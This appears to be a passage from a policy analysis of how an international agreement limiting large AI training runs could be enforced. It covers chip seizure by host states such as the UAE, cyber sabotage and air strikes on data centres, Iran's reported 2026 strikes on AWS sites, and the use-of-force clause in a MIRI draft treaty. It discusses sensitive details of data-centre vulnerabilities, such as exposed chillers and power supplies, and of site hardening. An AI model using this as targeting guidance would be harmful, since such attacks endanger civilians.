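The Gulf states already host American-designed chips. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned power supply of 5 gigawatts. Just Security summarises press reports that Washington would let the UAE buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia AI chips a year. The Emirati company G42 would get one fifth, and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest.

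The deal raises the same question of what a supplier can do if the host takes the chips, even though it is not an AI arms-control agreement and its reported terms do not ban large training runs. Just Security considers a seizure a real possibility, and says Gulf governments could "even try to seize control of the chips" if they decided that Washington was not keeping its side of the bargain, or that AI had become too important to leave in foreign hands. North Korea gave the first kind of reason when it ended the freeze, complaining that reactors and oil were late.

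The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. G42's reported share is about 100,000 chips a year. A firm under a senior official's control could therefore legally acquire as many chips each year as the host in the 58-day example would have to seize.

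The campus's first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026. That would power roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents, at about one kilowatt each including cooling. If the state took over such a site and had the staff and methods, it could match Grok 4's training run in about 29 days.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommend dividing chips among several companies, preferably with American firms in charge, because a state could not easily nationalise many data centres and make them work together. Dividing the chips helps if each site is small, but it would do less at the Abu Dhabi campus, where a single building phase could hold enough chips for a large run. They also recommend limiting the total number of chips, and warn that more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents within two years would put Gulf companies on course to build data centres as large as the leading American ones.

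When Just Security examined the deals, it was unclear what say Washington would have over the chips' use, what security information it would receive or how it could punish violations. Washington's clearest remedy was to stop future exports, but the UAE would still have the chips it had already received.

The UAE nevertheless has strong reasons not to seize them. It depends on the United States for replacement chips, and the campus is near an air base that hosts American troops. It has also promised to invest in American data centres, and the US government could freeze those assets. North Korea had no comparable stake in good relations with the United States. These ties make a seizure unlikely for now, but the agreement may have to last for decades.

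### Cyber operations

Other governments could try to hack a seized data centre's computers to disrupt the training run, damage its data or interfere with the cooling. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy many of Iran's enrichment centrifuges around 2010. The attack delayed Iran's programme, but Iran replaced the centrifuges and later enriched far more uranium.

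A data centre is in some ways a better target than a nuclear plant, because thousands of chips must work together and sabotage could spoil their results without anyone noticing. But the host could disconnect the site from the internet and keep training, since training needs only stored data and the fast connections inside the building. It could also restart from saved copies of the weights, so a disruption that staff caught quickly might delay training by only hours.

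Attackers who already had access to a data centre could act as soon as the host expelled the inspectors, but those starting from nothing might need longer than the training run lasts. Governments would therefore be tempted to break into each other's data centres while the agreement was still working. If the host discovered this, it would have good grounds to accuse the inspectors' governments of spying, an accusation North Korea and Iran also made.

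### The attacks on data centres in 2026

Iran's drone attacks in March 2026 gave the first real evidence of what strikes do to large data centres. Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli campaign that began on 28 February. Amazon Web Services (AWS) said that Iran had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that a drone had landed near a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power.

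*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the strikes were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict. Iran's Fars news agency said the attack in Bahrain was meant to find out how the site supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Sam Winter-Levy told the Financial Times that knocking out some of a site's chillers could take it fully offline. Cooling units and generators usually stand in the open, and operators design their fences and cameras to stop intruders on the ground.

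*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the effects lasted for months. A second group of AWS facilities in Bahrain went down in April, which took the company's whole Bahrain region offline. In September AWS said it could not recover data or resources held only in that region or in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

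Iran also said in July that it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) attributes the announcement to Iranian state-linked media, so the article is weak evidence of what the missiles hit.

These cases suggest that a few drones or missiles can stop a large data centre for much longer than 58 days. But AWS is a private company in a war zone, and most of its customers could move to other regions. A government determined to finish a training run would probably repair its site faster and accept more risk to its workers. Iran also attacked during an ongoing war, so the long outage does not show what a single raid would achieve.

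### Are data centres easier targets than plutonium?

A running data centre is much easier to hit. A register would give its location, and the operator could not move the chips without interrupting the work. In 2003, American planners were not certain where North Korea's fuel rods were. Even without a register, a site this large is hard to keep secret. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of the Abu Dhabi campus, whose location had not been public, and two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters.

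Attackers would also have longer to act against a training run than against North Korea's plutonium, which a strike could have missed once North Korea had moved and hidden it. A strike on a data centre could stop a 58-day run even on the fiftieth day. The host could still move saved copies of the partly trained model and finish training elsewhere, if it had enough other chips. After the run, it could copy the finished weights onto ordinary storage devices and hide them anywhere, making the model harder to destroy than plutonium.

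Destroying the cooling or power supply would also leave many chips intact, much as Iraq's reactor fuel survived the bombing of Tuwaitha. The host could dig the chips out and install them elsewhere. A strike would therefore give inspectors time to return, or other measures time to work, but it would not necessarily remove the capability.

Hosts can make strikes harder, and the UAE is already considering how. The Straits Times reports that officials may spread the Abu Dhabi project across several sites, put some of it underground and place the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. The new design includes interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment and probably stronger concrete and backup cooling. Dispersal would hamper a host with only 100,000 chips, but if the UAE split 5 gigawatts of data centres among fifty sites, each would still have 100 megawatts, enough to power roughly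 100,000 H100-equivalents for another two-month run.

Underground sites would still need power lines and a way to get rid of heat, so attackers could target equipment on the surface. But a host's protections against a hostile neighbour would also work against governments enforcing an AI agreement. If those governments rely on the threat of force, they need to negotiate limits on burying and defending large sites before construction starts.

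Bombing a data centre would not spread radioactive material, but it could harm civilians who depend on its services, as the March attacks did by disrupting banking, payments and delivery apps. An agreement could reduce that harm by keeping hospitals' and banks' computers away from large AI clusters.

The main obstacle to a strike in 2003, however, was that North Korea could retaliate against Seoul. Governments could hit a data centre more reliably than hidden plutonium, but they would still hesitate if its owner could retaliate on that scale.

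### What Article XII would authorise

The MIRI draft would set out in advance when its members may use force. Under Article XII, a member may take "protective actions" against any state or group, inside or outside the agreement. The member must first have credible evidence that the target is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in violation of the draft's rules, or is about to. The permitted actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chip clusters and military attacks on AI hardware.

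The action must be necessary and proportionate, and force is a last resort. Except in emergencies, the member should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the action to take territory or change a government. As soon as security allows, it must also publish a statement of the attack's purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it.

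The attack must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, the target verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or the attacking state itself concludes that the threat has passed. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these rules. The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards and can respond to an improper one with measures such as sanctions.

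Because no vote is needed beforehand, one member could attack even if the Council were deadlocked. That avoids the delay that helped North Korea, but lets the attacking state judge its own evidence. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could block an unfavourable finding when the Council reviewed the attack.

The required evidence may be hard to get, because outsiders probably could not tell what a seized data centre was computing. The host could say it was only answering customers' questions with an existing model. Members could agree to treat running a large cluster without inspectors as sufficient evidence. That rule would be quicker to apply, but a dispute over inspectors' access could then end in an air strike.

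The legal basis is also uncertain. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Governments have long disagreed about how far this permits force before an attack. States that joined the agreement would at least have accepted Article XII, but those that had not joined could regard a strike as aggression.

### Pretexts and escalation

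A government might claim to be preventing superintelligence when it really wanted to weaken a rival's economy or army. The United States partly justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq with claims about banned weapons that turned out to be false. Evidence about AI training would be at least as easy to misread, and a false claim would be harder to disprove once bombs had destroyed the computers.

Scher and colleagues reply that similar agreements often leave the threat of force unstated and stating it makes deterrence clearer and allows explicit limits. They have a point, since Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 without any clause like Article XII. A government that attacked under the clause would have to name its targets and say when it would stop. But the clause would also give it a legal argument and a promise from other members not to retaliate, which might make a doubtful attack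 more tempting.

That promise would also do little to restrain the state under attack. Iran responded to the strikes of 2026 by attacking neighbours where American forces were based, including those neighbours' data centres. A host with missiles or allies could do the same, so the members enforcing the agreement would have to protect other countries' data centres too.

### When the host is the United States or China

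Most of these measures would be far weaker against the two countries with most of the chips. Both have nuclear weapons, and each could veto action by the Security Council or the MIRI draft's Executive Council. Finke relies mainly on reputation to hold such countries to an agreement.

Scher and colleagues think leaders who understood the danger would be willing to use limited force as a last resort. In their view, superintelligence built too early would threaten its builder as much as anyone else, so a well-informed government would have no reason to break out. They would reserve force for use against governments that wrongly expected to benefit. Yet a government that seized its chips would already have shown that it did not accept this argument, or that it feared its rivals more. Another state would attack it only if it thought a forbidden training run was more dangerous than a possible nuclear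 war. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough even to agree to a halt.

The other country would more likely respond by resuming its own AI development. That prospect could deter a breakout, as in Gan's model, but would not stop a training run the host had already begun. If both countries continued, the agreement would have failed.

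Licences and shut-off devices look more promising between great powers because they could stop the chips without an attack on the other country's territory. They would still be dangerous, because a country that lost its AI systems in a crisis might fear that an attack was coming, especially if its military relied on them. Negotiators could exempt military computers, but those might include enough chips for a forbidden training run. Keeping the exempt clusters small would reduce that risk if inspectors could check their size.

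### Whether states would accept such terms

Governments may refuse to host chips that foreigners can switch off or bomb. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy acknowledge that foreign governments will not want a supplier to have the power to end their access. Finke's warning about treaties that restrict sovereignty too much also applies here, since a state that felt trapped might join and then look for ways to disable the controls.

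The UAE's experience suggests smaller states will accept considerable control in return for chips. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres. It had few alternatives. In 2025 Malaysia announced the first planned deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, which involved only 3,000 chips. But the UAE made those concessions to obtain the chips, and nothing in the reported terms lets Washington disable them afterwards.

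Suppliers can demand the most before they deliver. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought in May 2025 that Washington probably had more leverage over the Gulf than it would have for years to come. Governments that want locks in the chips or limits on fortified sites should therefore make these a condition of the first shipment. The United States and China cannot pressure each other this way over chips they already have, so each would probably accept outside control of its own chips only if the other accepted similar control.
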